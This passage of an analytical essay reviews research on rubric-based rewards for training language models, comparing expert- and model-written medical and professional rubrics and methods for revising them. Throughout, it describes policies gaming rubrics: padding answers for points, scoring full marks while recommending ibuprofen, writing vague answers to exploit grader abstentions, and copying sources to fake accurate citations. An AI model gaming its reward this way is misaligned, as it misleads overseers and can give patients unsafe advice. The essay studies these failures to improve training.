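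The adjustment can change a ranking. The medical model KMed-31B wrote about 4,100 characters per answer on Hard, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 1,700. After adjustment they scored 25.3 and 41.2. Working backwards from the lengths gives unadjusted scores of about 42 and 39, so the model that seemed slightly better became much worse. Applied to the policy of Mahmoud and colleagues, the rate for Professional would cut its gain on HealthBench from 0.096 to about 0.056, and the rate for Hard would turn it into a small loss. (OpenAI's rates are meant for other sets of prompts, so this is only a rough guide.)

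The same adjustment would be weaker than it looks as a training reward. Suppose the extra sentence with a 10 per cent chance of meeting a 5-point criterion is 100 characters long. The adjustment subtracts 0.003 at the lower rate and 0.008 at the higher one, but the sentence adds 0.025 on average, so the policy would learn to include it. A developer could raise the rate, but would then also penalise sentences that patients need. The fixed length limit that Goel and colleagues used at least doesn't depend on the number of points available. Neither method would catch the advice about ibuprofen, which is only about 50 characters long.

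### Attacking the rubric before training

The third remedy is to look for omissions before the policy learns to exploit them. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models take turns attacking and repairing a rubric. In the paper's simplest example, a model-written rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only whether the answer named Paris, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks.

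In each round, an attacking model writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion but contains a serious defect. A grader checks that the answer earns full marks, and a separate judge checks that the defect is real and makes the answer much worse. If both checks succeed, another model revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model confirms that the sound criteria were kept. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

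A successful attack on the head-injury rubric might be the answer that meets every criterion but recommends ibuprofen. The repair might be to add the criterion "does not recommend ibuprofen or a similar painkiller". An attack can show that a criterion is missing, whereas Surge's tests with edited answers check whether the grader applies the existing criteria correctly.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt gave the better answer the higher score 70.1 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Attack and repair raised this to 77.1 per cent, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best competing method. In one of the sets, the rubrics grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on average, so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

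The attacker needed to write out the bad answer. When it only described possible defects and the repairing model acted on the description, the figure was 71.7 per cent, barely better than with no attack. On two of the nine sets it was lower than with no attack, in one case 69.1 against 74.7, perhaps because criteria against imagined faults also penalised good answers. An expert who adds negative criteria without looking at actual bad answers runs the same risk.

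The team then trained three small policies on 2,000 ordinary chat prompts, using GPT-4.1 to judge the results. Their rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On AlpacaEval, the share of comparisons that Qwen2.5-7B won rose from 27.7 to 39.6 per cent, but only from 28.9 to 33.6 per cent after a correction for length. The correction also halved the gain for Qwen3-4B, but made no difference for the smallest policy. So attack and repair improved the policies even after the correction, but for two of the three, a good part of the apparent improvement came with longer answers, which could happen even if every criterion was correct.

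Yang and colleagues note that a judge's mistake about a defect can end up in the rubric. The loop also ends when the attacker stops finding successful attacks, though the rubric may still have gaps. The policy will write far more answers than the attacker did, which is one reason some developers revise rubrics during training.

All of these tests started from model-written rubrics and used models in every role, but a physician could follow the same procedure with her own rubric. Even if she didn't think of painkillers when writing it, she would probably see the problem at once in an answer that recommends ibuprofen and scores 20 out of 20. Confirming the defect and writing a new criterion would take her a few minutes.

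## Whether a model can write the rubric instead of an expert

In the attack and repair tests, language models both wrote the original rubrics and repaired them. Many developers would like to produce all their training rubrics this way, because a physician can take hours to write criteria that apply to only one prompt. If a model's criteria were as good, developers wouldn't need physicians to write rubrics and could perhaps pay them only to check the model's.

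### How much the expert supplies

Expert involvement in writing a rubric can take four forms, from most to least. The expert can write every criterion, as in HealthBench, PRBench and ProfBench. She can correct a draft that a model wrote. She can write only an answer to the prompt, which a model turns into criteria. Or she can supply nothing for the prompt, and a model writes the criteria alone.

Some methods fall between the last two steps, because people supply material about other prompts. Tkachenko and colleagues describe one of these, OpenRubrics, as a small model trained to write rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was preferred. RubricHub, which supplied the rubrics for Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, belongs at the bottom. It pools criteria from several models and compares strong answers.

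Editing a draft rubric is the step with the least evidence. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to act safely, compares human-revised rubrics with rubrics written by three models for the same 200 training tasks. The four sets of rubrics gave broadly similar scores to the same answers, but the human-revised ones were generally stricter. The researchers think this is because people mainly corrected criteria that were too permissive or too vague.

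GPT-5.1's rubrics came closest to the human-revised ones, with an average weighted difference in scores of 0.115. When the researchers had the model write five rubrics for the same task, the scores differed by 0.120, so human revision changed the scores about as much as having the model write another rubric. But human revision mostly made the rubric stricter, while a new draft may be stricter or more lenient. A stricter first criterion would have kept answer B from earning 10 points for "it would be good to have him looked at".

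### Rubrics built from a reference answer

*Rubrics as Rewards*, the much-cited paper by Gunjal and colleagues, belongs on the third step. Models wrote all of the roughly 40,000 rubrics in its main experiments. GPT-4o wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical prompt using a reference answer, and o3-mini, another OpenAI model, did the same for science. The prompts and reference answers came from public collections. According to the paper, either an expert or a stronger language model may write a reference answer, so even this step doesn't guarantee that an expert was involved.

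A reference answer may contribute little to the rubric a model writes from it. In one sample science rubric, the question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" could affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. From this the model wrote seven criteria, only one of which checks that claim. Another gives 4 points for explaining, with an example, how immulcifiers modify solubility.

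The term in the question doesn't exist in chemistry, and the questioner presumably meant emulsifiers. A chemist might have rewarded an answer that pointed this out, but this rubric rewards one that treats the term as real. The reference answer would earn 5 of the 24 positive points.

HealthBench allowed a direct comparison because it has both physicians' rubrics and human-written answers. Gunjal and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, changing only the source of the reward, and tested each version on 1,000 other prompts. GPT-4o-mini graded the test answers against the physicians' criteria.

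| What the policy learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Marks from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The policy trained on model-written rubrics scored as well as the one trained on physicians' rubrics when the model writing them had a reference answer, even though the test also used physicians' rubrics, which should have favoured the second policy. Without the reference answer, the score fell by 3.9 points. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial. But when they tried several models as rubric writers without reference answers, the policy trained on GPT-4o's rubrics scored 34.2, only 0.6 below the one trained on the physicians'. Policies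 trained on the other five models' rubrics scored between 31.1 and 32.7.

These differences are small, and the paper gives no margin of error for them. In its separate test of rubric design, a run that appears to use the same set-up as the 35.9 run scored 37.2. If chance can move a score by 1.3 points, the 1.1-point gap between model-written and physicians' rubrics shows only that they were about equally useful for training this small policy with this grader.

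The poor result from imitation is not very surprising, because HealthBench's human-written answers don't score highly on its rubrics, and a policy that copies such answers shouldn't either. An expert's answer was more useful as source material for a rubric than as an example to copy, at least when responses are scored with a rubric.

A reference answer can also make a rubric too narrow. Tkachenko and colleagues had one model find flaws in an answer by comparing it with an expert's, and another turn those flaws into criteria. The new criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices. For example, if the physician's answer told the family to call an ambulance, an answer that told them to drive the patient to hospital at once might get no credit.

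### Training on rubrics that people wrote

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models follow complicated instructions. It has 1,645 conversations with expert-written rubrics of up to 20 criteria. The person who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric, so that the criteria would match what they wanted, and other people reviewed the rubric in several rounds. The Meta team kept only prompts on which a model's answer had failed.

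Those rubrics are for testing. For training, the Meta team considered it impractical for people to write a rubric for every prompt, so they used a small set of expert-written data to train a model that writes rubrics. They also trained a grader on human verdicts. Mehta and colleagues report that it reached an F1 of 0.728 against human verdicts, compared with 0.515 for an ordinary model. Policies can learn to exploit particular criteria, so the team added further criteria to the reward to discourage this.

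With this method, the share of AdvancedIF prompts on which Meta's Llama 4 Maverick met every criterion rose by 6.7 percentage points. Experts influenced the reward through their examples but did not write the rubric used to score any particular answer.

Rao and Callison-Burch trained on AdvancedIF's own criteria on a small scale. They trained a small Qwen3 model on four-fifths of the 402 single-turn prompts and held out the other 81 for evaluation. The average score on those 81 rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and grading the whole run cost about $12. The gain is probably overstated, because they evaluated the model ten times on the same 81 prompts and reported the best result.

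The strongest claim for expert authors comes from *ComplexConstraints*, in which experts at Surge AI wrote every training rubric. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of the prompts, and the share of criteria it met on unseen prompts rose from 57.9 to 73.4 per cent. A Qwen3 model about 60 times larger met 73.9 per cent without this training. The trained model also improved on AdvancedIF, where the share of prompts on which it met every criterion rose from 28.2 to 36.6 per cent, and on MultiChallenge, a test with long conversations, where its pass rate rose from 41.1 to 51.2 per cent.

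Mehta and colleagues point out that their gain of 8.4 points on AdvancedIF is larger than Meta's 6.7, and suggest that a model learns more per example from expert rubrics than from model-written ones. They fairly call the comparison "suggestive rather than controlled". The two teams trained different models, and a small model that starts at 28.2 per cent may have more easy gains to make. Mehta and colleagues also ran the training only once. Most importantly, nobody trained the same small model on model-written rubrics for the same 900 prompts. Surge's experts also wrote those prompts and tuned their difficulty, so much of the gain may come from the prompts.

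AdvancedIF was also a less independent test than Mehta and colleagues imply by describing it as independently authored. He and colleagues name Surge as the vendor they worked with on the benchmark, and Surge AI writes on its website that it helped Meta build it. Some of the gain may therefore come from the policy learning what Surge's rubric writers tend to ask for. This objection doesn't obviously apply to MultiChallenge, where the gain was larger.

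### What unaided models miss

*RubricBench* reports a much wider gap between human-written and model-written rubrics. It has 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human judgment of which is better. For each prompt, two people separately wrote rubrics without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged them. Model judges picked the better answer about 58 per cent of the time with rubrics they wrote themselves, and about 27 percentage points more often with the human rubrics.

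The researchers attribute this to unstated requirements. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs places to rest, and an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon. Models checked explicit instructions well but often left out implicit requirements like these.

The choice of pairs probably explains part of the gap. The researchers looked for prompts with many requirements, answers with faulty reasoning, and pairs in which the worse answer was longer, neater or more confident. A model that mistakes a polished answer for a good one will do badly on these, and its rubrics may have the same weakness. The gap could be much smaller on ordinary prompts, as the results of Gunjal and colleagues suggest.

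*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compares rubrics that Qwen3-14B wrote for HealthBench prompts with the physicians' rubrics. In one prompt, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' rubric has 14 criteria. It rewards telling her to work with the staff at the post, who can stabilise her while she waits for transport, and naming complications such as a prolapsed umbilical cord. One criterion takes off 10 points for recommending manoeuvres she could never perform on herself.

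The model's rubric has 10 criteria, most of them sensible. It rewards an answer for recommending transfer to a hospital, listing danger signs and explaining how to arrange transport. It contains nothing about the staff or about impossible manoeuvres, which an author would think of only by picturing the woman's situation.

The rubric also has a simpler fault, which Dhole and Agichtein don't discuss. Five of its criteria describe good behaviour but carry negative weights. For example, an answer loses 5 points if it "avoids suggesting any home management of complications". The positive weights add up to 17 and the negative ones to −17, so an answer that met every criterion would score 0. If this mistake was common, it would help explain why the human-written answers averaged −0.035 under the model's rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians'. Some of the weakness of unaided rubrics may come from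 such sign errors, which a stronger model or a simple check could fix.

Their own method reuses experts' criteria for other prompts by showing the model the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar prompts before it writes a new one. The share of physicians' criteria with no match in the model's rubric fell from 56 to 41 per cent, using the stricter of two thresholds for a match. The new rubrics were more repetitive, often counting the same point twice by rewarding an answer for advising transfer and penalising it for failing to.

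Tkachenko and colleagues also gave their model examples of expert rubrics for other prompts in the same collection and saw no improvement. Perhaps this is because they didn't choose similar prompts, or because their detailed instructions already covered what the model could learn from the examples.

### How Rubricon builds a rubric

*Rubricon*, the method of Tkachenko and colleagues, is the most elaborate of these. It can use an expert's answer or notes but doesn't need them. It starts from eight sample answers to the prompt, five by a strong model (GPT-5.1) and three by a weak one (Llama 3.1 8B). GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics independently, and a grader checks all eight answers against every criterion. The software then computes for each criterion

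edge = (share of strong answers that meet it) − (share of weak answers that meet it)

If four of the five strong answers about the head injury name three warning signs, and one of the three weak answers does, the edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The draft with the highest average edge becomes the starting rubric.

The next stage adds criteria in four passes:

1. The model takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
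2. It lists what the prompt asks for and adds whatever the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric may fail to catch, and turns their defects into criteria.
4. It writes an answer that is meant to satisfy the whole rubric, and adds what a good answer would still need.

The last stage removes a criterion if its edge is below −0.10 or if a model judges that an evasive or weak answer could meet it. The adding and removing stages then run a second time.

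To test the generated rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues had eight models answer each prompt, ranked the answers once by the generated rubric and once by the expert-written one, and computed the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table includes OpenRubrics and two competing methods that used the same model and material. ACE is a set of everyday consumer questions.

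| Method | HealthBench | PRBench | ProfBench | ACE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubricon | 0.388 | 0.516 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.428 |
| RRD, which splits broad criteria into finer ones | 0.365 | 0.497 | 0.394 | 0.316 | 0.393 |
| An AI agent free to choose its own procedure | 0.294 | 0.363 | 0.283 | 0.333 | 0.318 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.202 | 0.276 | 0.167 |

OpenRubrics is a much smaller model and saw only the prompt, so its low figures don't show that its training method is worse. Rubricon's best single draft averaged 0.364, so the stages after drafting account for a modest part of the final 0.428.

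Filtering criteria by their edge assumes that the stronger model's answers are better in whatever respect the criterion describes. Suppose the physician wants an answer short enough for a frightened daughter to read on her phone. If all three weak answers are short and only one of the five strong ones is, a criterion for brevity has an edge of 0.20 − 1.00 = −0.80, and the software deletes it. Rubricon would therefore tend to delete criteria that penalize faults more common in stronger models, and excessive length may well be such a fault.

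The second reason for removing criteria also has a drawback. In a HealthBench prompt that the paper uses as an example, the user's friend has eaten peanuts and has a swollen throat and trouble breathing, and the user asks whether to "just take over the counter meds". The last stage removed two criteria, one that the answer must not reassure the user that this is safe to manage at home and one that it must not call such medicines adequate treatment. An answer that says almost nothing would meet both, so they look worthless as measures of an answer's merits.

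For this prompt, removing these and other criteria raised the correlation with the physicians' ranking from 0.420 to 0.925. But a current model is unlikely to tell this user that his friend can stay at home, so the eight test answers give no reason to keep a rule against it. A small policy in training may well give that advice, and its answer could keep most of its points, as answer C did when it urged the family to go to hospital and then told them they could safely wait. Rubricon uses only positive weights, so it can't turn a deleted criterion into a penalty.

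Rubricon did better than RRD in training. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts with each method's rubrics, then scored it on 500 others with the physicians' criteria. The model scored 0.739 with Rubricon and 0.708 with RRD. Two other graders gave the same answers lower scores, one of them by about 0.17, but Rubricon still led by about 0.03 with both.

### What a correlation of 0.43 can show

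A correlation of 0.43 leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Suppose the physicians' rubric ranks eight answers from 1 to 8, and the model's rubric ranks the same answers 5, 1, 6, 2, 3, 8, 4 and 7, which gives a correlation of 0.43. The two rubrics agree on the order of 19 of the 28 pairs, where guessing would get 14 on average, but the model's rubric ranks the physicians' top answer fifth.

Whether this result is poor depends on how closely two experts' rubrics would agree, and there seems to be no published figure for that. HealthBench, PRBench and ProfBench each give one finished rubric per prompt. The two annotators in *RubricBench* wrote separately, but the reviewer merged their versions.

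If two physicians' rubrics typically correlated at 0.45, a model's rubric at 0.43 would be about as good as a second physician's. If they correlated at 0.90, it would be far behind. The agreement between experts also limits how high any score can go. When each expert's ranking is a noisy version of the same true order, with independent errors of equal size,

highest expected correlation with one expert = √(correlation between two experts)

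With 0.45 between experts, even a perfect ranking would reach only about 0.67.

The nearest evidence on how much experts differ comes from models. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), model evaluators that each wrote their own rubric barely agreed in their scores, with an average correlation of 0.22 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.25 for Qwen3-235B. When they all used the same rubrics, the correlation rose to about 0.59. The researchers think the separate rubrics were different but valid ways of judging. If experts differ as much as these models did, 0.43 is a good score, but nobody has shown that they do.

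Dhole and Agichtein scored one human-written answer to each of 300 prompts under both kinds of rubric and computed the correlation across prompts. It was 0.43 for the unaided rubrics and up to 0.55 for those written with similar examples. These correlations look similar to the within-prompt figure, but they measure whether the two kinds of rubric agree on which prompts were answered well. GRPO compares answers to a single prompt, so the within-prompt figure is the relevant one for training. Even that figure may overstate the agreement during training, because eight different models probably write more varied answers than one policy does, and similar answers are harder to rank.

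Correlations are more useful for comparing methods. Rubricon beat RRD on all four sets, so it probably comes closer to what the experts wrote. But the comparison uses the experts' rubrics as the standard, so it can't show whether a model's extra criterion, such as one against ibuprofen, covers something the expert forgot.

### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to train the same policy on expert-written and model-written rubrics and then have experts judge the answers. Gunjal and colleagues trained on both kinds of rubric, but GPT-4o-mini judged the results against physicians' rubrics. Goel and colleagues had experts compare research plans, but all their training rubrics came from a model. Tkachenko and colleagues trained on the physicians' rubrics to find good settings for their experiment, but they left that run out of their comparison of trained policies.

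A rubric-based test can't reward what its rubrics omit. If physicians' rubrics and a model's rubrics both leave out a warning against ibuprofen, policies trained on each can get the same score while giving the same dangerous advice. If only one set includes the warning, a test built on the other set won't show the difference.

Most of this evidence comes from Scale, Handshake and Surge, which all sell expert data. Surge claims that models learn more per example from expert rubrics, but this claim favors its business and was not tested against a control. Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a model could match physicians' rubrics is somewhat more credible because it is less favorable to Scale's business, though Scale could still sell reference answers.

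Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the rubrics that a method like theirs produces. They acknowledge that these rubrics are far from perfect, so the recommendation follows, though it also serves Handshake's interests. They say reviewing still saves an enormous amount of time compared with writing from scratch, but they don't report how long a review takes or how much reviewers change. On PRBench, Rubricon's rubrics average 39 criteria and the experts' average 17, so a lawyer reviewing one would have to read more than twice as many criteria as she would have written.

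## Who revises the rubric as the model learns

A lawyer approves a rubric before training starts, but the model's answers change during training, so a rubric that fits the early answers may stop fitting.

### How a rubric ages

One cause is that the model has learned to meet most of the criteria. Suppose every answer about the head injury now urges emergency assessment today, names three warning signs, mentions the drug and never says that waiting is safe. The answers differ only in whether they use plain words, which is worth 2 points. GRPO enlarges small gaps in reward, so those 2 points affect the policy as strongly as the choice between hospital and home did at the start. Once every answer uses plain words too, the model learns nothing from the prompt. Ding and colleagues point out that this can also happen at the beginning, when a weak policy fails almost every criterion.

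The other cause is that the policy starts doing things the rubric's author didn't foresee, such as recommending ibuprofen or praising its own answers. Attacking the rubric before training, as in *Rubric Armor*, finds only the faults that the attacking model's answers happen to expose.

People's criteria also change once they see answers. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners build automatic checks for a simple task, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. A tool suggested criteria, and the participants marked outputs as good or bad.

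Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted existing ones. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Another had not considered whether "Nike" should count if the tweet contained only the hashtag. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Shankar and colleagues call this pattern criteria drift and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before judging outputs.

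The study was small, the task was easy and nobody trained a model on the criteria, but its result fits Hart's point that rule-makers have to decide some questions when the case arises. Rubric suppliers partly allow for this. The people who wrote ProfBench's rubrics used them to grade three models' answers, and Surge's writers read several answers before drafting. Neither group saw what a model writes after hundreds of training steps.

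The participants whose criteria drifted to "most" may have realised what they had wanted all along, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do. Anyone who revises a rubric by looking at the policy's answers risks lowering the standard in this way. *MetaRubric* guards against this by accepting a reworded criterion only if it makes the grader agree more closely with reference judgments on held-out cases.

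### Adding criteria during training

In most published methods, a language model does the revising. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start from a human-written rubric and add to it at every training step:

1. The policy answers the prompt, and so does a control model, which is either the untrained policy or the policy from the previous step.
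2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers. For each pair it looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and writes them as criteria with positive weights.
3. In a separate request, a model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The instructions in the second step tell o3-mini to look for answers that game the rubric and to base every criterion on something in one of the two answers. By comparing the answers, o3-mini may detect that the policy has begun to recommend ibuprofen, but only if the control model doesn't recommend it too.

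In one example from the paper, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Rezaei and colleagues present this as a strength that the fixed rubric fails to reward. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a chemist would probably count the claim as an error. If o3-mini also treated the claim as a strength, the policy would earn points for repeating it.

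Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 everyday prompts and, separately, on 1,864 physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics prompts with expert-written rubrics. In the table, the AlpacaEval columns come from training on the everyday prompts, and the other two come from training on the science and mathematics prompts. The control model in the last row is the policy from the previous step.

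| Reward | AlpacaEval wins | Same, corrected for length | Score on unseen expert rubrics | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 33.6% | 34.7% |
| Fixed, model-written | 39.5% | 28.2% | 37.1% | 36.6% |
| Fixed, human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| Human-written plus new criteria | 55.0% | 30.4% | 41.5% | 38.1% |

The new criteria raised the AlpacaEval figure by 8.6 points over the human-written rubrics alone, but by only 2.4 after the correction for length. The gain of 1.9 points on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about four of its 198 questions. The third column is more persuasive because its test rubrics contain only the experts' own criteria. The model-written additions therefore seem to have moved the policy towards what experts ask for, although GPT-4.1-mini graded both the training and the test. Comparing pairs also mattered, since accuracy on GPQA-Diamond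 fell to 33.6 per cent, below the untrained model, when o3-mini was given one answer at a time.

In this procedure, no expert reads the new criteria. In one published sample, the prompt asks for an economical synthesis of a ring-shaped hydrocarbon from glyoxal, but five of the six criteria listed for one version of the method concern the protection of human neurons, which a chemist would have quickly noticed. The paper doesn't explain this, and it may be a slip in preparing the figure. If the criteria did enter training, they probably did little harm, because every answer about the synthesis would fail them and lose the same points.

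*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to search the web and write reports with citations. In this kind of work, a rubric can also become outdated when the policy finds a source the rubric's author didn't know. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from web search results, and those criteria stay in use throughout. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's answers and the material the policy found. It adds positive criteria for useful discoveries and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying retrieved passages word for word to make the citations look accurate. GPT-4.1-mini then grades the answers. The software deletes any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same and keeps a limited number of those on which the scores differ most.

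Revising the rubrics raised the average score on three tests by up to 2 points over the initial rubrics alone, and the gap widened during training. When Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, their starting model, both to write criteria and to grade, the average after 1,000 steps was 58.3 instead of 59.6, compared with 53.9 before reinforcement learning. By these measures, the reviser doesn't have to be stronger than the policy, though one built on the same model is likely to miss the same problems.

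Deleting criteria that no longer separate answers reduces the amount of grading, but a criterion that every answer meets may still be useful. Suppose GPT-4.1 adds a criterion against recommending ibuprofen, and the policy stops recommending it. Every answer now meets the criterion, so the software deletes it. If the advice returns, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again. A physician would presumably have kept the criterion.

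People wrote or checked the rubrics used to test this model, and medical experts helped prepare 47 test questions about disease-causing gene variants. In the training method, however, experts have no role in approving the criteria.

### Training the rubric writer as well

In *EvoRubrics*, Ding and colleagues train the model that writes the rubrics alongside the policy. Both are one base model with two small sets of extra parameters, one for answering and one for writing rubrics. For each prompt, the policy writes four answers and the generator writes four rubrics. A grader, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer against every rubric. An answer's reward is its average over the four rubrics, and each rubric earns a reward of its own:

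rubric reward = ¼ × (spread + variety + similarity + usefulness)

Spread is the standard deviation of the rubric's scores for the four answers, and variety is how much its criteria differ in meaning. Similarity is a model's rating of how closely the rubric matches the one physicians wrote for the same prompt. Usefulness is how much the answers' scores on the physicians' rubric rise after the policy revises them with the new rubric in view.

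Spread penalizes saturated rubrics, but it doesn't depend on how they rank the answers. A rubric that ranks the answers in exactly the wrong order can have the same spread as one that ranks them correctly. Only similarity and usefulness tie the generator to medical judgment, and both rely on the physicians' rubrics. Ding and colleagues also tried a version without the physicians' rubrics, which drops similarity and measures usefulness on the generator's own rubric.

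The table shows the share of available points earned on HealthBench Hard and on Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts, which have model-written rubrics. Training used only HealthBench prompts that are not in HealthBench Hard.

| Reward | HealthBench Hard, 4B policy | HealthBench Hard, 8B policy | Gunjal's prompts, 4B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.8% | 34.3% | 45.7% |
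| Physicians' rubrics, fixed | 27.8% | 38.3% | 42.2% |
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | 8.0% | 37.7% | 38.7% |
| Trained generator, with physicians' rubrics | 36.6% | 42.3% | 60.5% |
| Trained generator, without them | 34.0% | not given | 41.7% |

Without the physicians' rubrics, the generator still raised the 4B policy's score on HealthBench Hard by about 10 points. But on the other medical prompts, the policy's score fell below its starting point, while the version that used the physicians' rubrics gained almost 15 points. Ding and colleagues warn that a generator and policy built on the same model may amplify shared biases, and that the rubrics may drift towards narrow criteria.

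Each experiment was run once, and the method that Rezaei and colleagues had found helpful did very badly here with the smaller policy. That could be because this comparison used four answers per prompt instead of 16, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about every figure in the table. Training the generator took 78 per cent longer than training on fixed rubrics, while Online Rubrics Elicitation took 26 per cent longer.

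Physicians influence this method through rubrics they wrote earlier, but they don't read the ones it generates. The paper prints two generated rubrics, one of them for a user who asks which signs of severe throat swelling may call for immediate drainage. That rubric deducts 7 points for listing signs such as stridor, the harsh breathing noise of a narrowed airway, and 6 more for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. Its positive criteria total 32 points, so an answer that does both of these sensible things loses 13/32, or 0.41, of the maximum score. Averaging over four rubrics reduces this error only if the other three are sound.

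### Sending doubtful grades to an expert

An expert could rule on verdicts that the grader flags as doubtful, rather than read new criteria. In Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software, the grader can return "cannot assess", but all four ways of handling that reply leave the decision to the software.

In their tests, the default was to skip any criterion on which the grader abstained, which can be risky in training. Suppose the grader credits answer B with the warning signs, the drug and plain words, finds no fault, and abstains on "urges emergency assessment today". Skipping that criterion gives B 10 of the remaining 10 points, a reward of 1.00, while a "not met" verdict would give it 10/20, or 0.50. A policy could therefore raise its reward by writing answers too vague to grade. Scoring an abstention as zero removes this incentive, but then abstaining has the same effect as a "not met"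 verdict.

Rao and Callison-Burch designed the reply for answers that contain too little information to assess. A hard case is different because the answer may be clear but not covered by the rubric.

Disagreement among several graders is another possible warning. Autorubric records how far they agree, and Rao and Callison-Burch recommend that people review the cases with low agreement, but they didn't test this. They tested voting on 80 artificial chatbot conversations with six criteria each. Voting across three or five runs of the same model improved Gemini 3 Flash by at most 1.1 points and made GPT-5.4-nano worse by 2.0 to 4.1 points. A panel of three different models matched the reference labels on 57.1 per cent of verdicts, compared with 60.4 per cent for Gemini alone. Voting is therefore a poor substitute for an arbiter, and these tests don't show whether a split vote is a good reason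 to call one.

Experts can also audit a sample. Rezaei and colleagues had people grade two to six answers to each of 500 prompts in each of their two collections. At 18 criteria per prompt, the expert collection would have required between 18,000 and 54,000 verdicts. The team used the human verdicts to choose a grader. The candidates averaged 0.768 on expert prompts and 0.811 on everyday ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect grader scores 1. These verdicts covered only the original criteria and came before training, so they don't measure how well the grader handled the criteria that o3-mini added later.

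### What an expert team could check

The same experiment allows a rough estimate of the work involved in checking more. The expert collection has 1,864 training prompts with 33,554 criteria, and the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt in each of three passes. If the grader checked every answer against every criterion, the original rubrics needed

33,554 criteria × 16 answers × 3 passes = 1.61 million verdicts

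About eight new criteria per prompt in each pass add 0.72 million (1,864 × 8 × 16 × 3), for a total of 2.33 million. The table assumes an expert needs one minute for a verdict or a criterion and 15 minutes to compare two answers, and earns $100 an hour, the rate for doctoral-level answers in the OpenAI project. The second row uses the 21.5 per cent disagreement rate between two graders that Rao and Callison-Burch found on research reports, which may not hold for other answers.

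| What experts check | Number | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every verdict | 2.33 million | 38,800 | $3.9 million |
| Verdicts on which two graders disagree | 500,000 | 8,300 | $830,000 |
| Every new criterion | 44,700 | 750 | $75,000 |
| A 1 per cent sample of verdicts | 23,300 | 390 | $39,000 |
| 200 pairs of answers, without the rubric | 200 | 50 | $5,000 |

Grading with a model costs far less. Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $12 for a training run of 50 steps, each with 32 prompts, eight answers per prompt and an average of 7.44 criteria per answer. That comes to about 95,000 verdicts. At the same rate, 2.33 million verdicts would cost roughly $290.

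Ten experts working full time for a week could check 24,000 verdicts, or about 1 per cent, and the rest would reach the policy unchecked. This sample would measure the grader's overall error rate to within about half a percentage point, but it would be much less useful for finding the criteria that the grader misreads. There are about 78,000 old and new criteria, so the experts would see fewer than one verdict for every three criteria.

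Reading the new criteria is a better use of an expert's time, because in this method each criterion determines 16 verdicts. But o3-mini wrote more criteria during training than the experts had written beforehand, and reviewers would have to keep up. With the batch size in Ding and colleagues' time analysis, the generator produces about 160 criteria in each 7.3-minute step. At a minute per criterion, about 22 physicians would have to read at the same time. A developer could instead revise the rubric only at a few fixed points, as *MetaRubric* does, and have an expert approve the changes before training resumes. The expert might start with the criteria that change which answer in a group scores highest. Both ideas are proposals, and none of the three revision methods described here includes such a review.

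Goel and colleagues set a precedent for the last row of the table by having experts compare research plans. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. That would be enough to confirm or refute a preference as strong as the one Mahmoud and colleagues reported, where model judges preferred the untrained policy 78.4 per cent of the time, but not one as weak as their 57 per cent on HealthBench.

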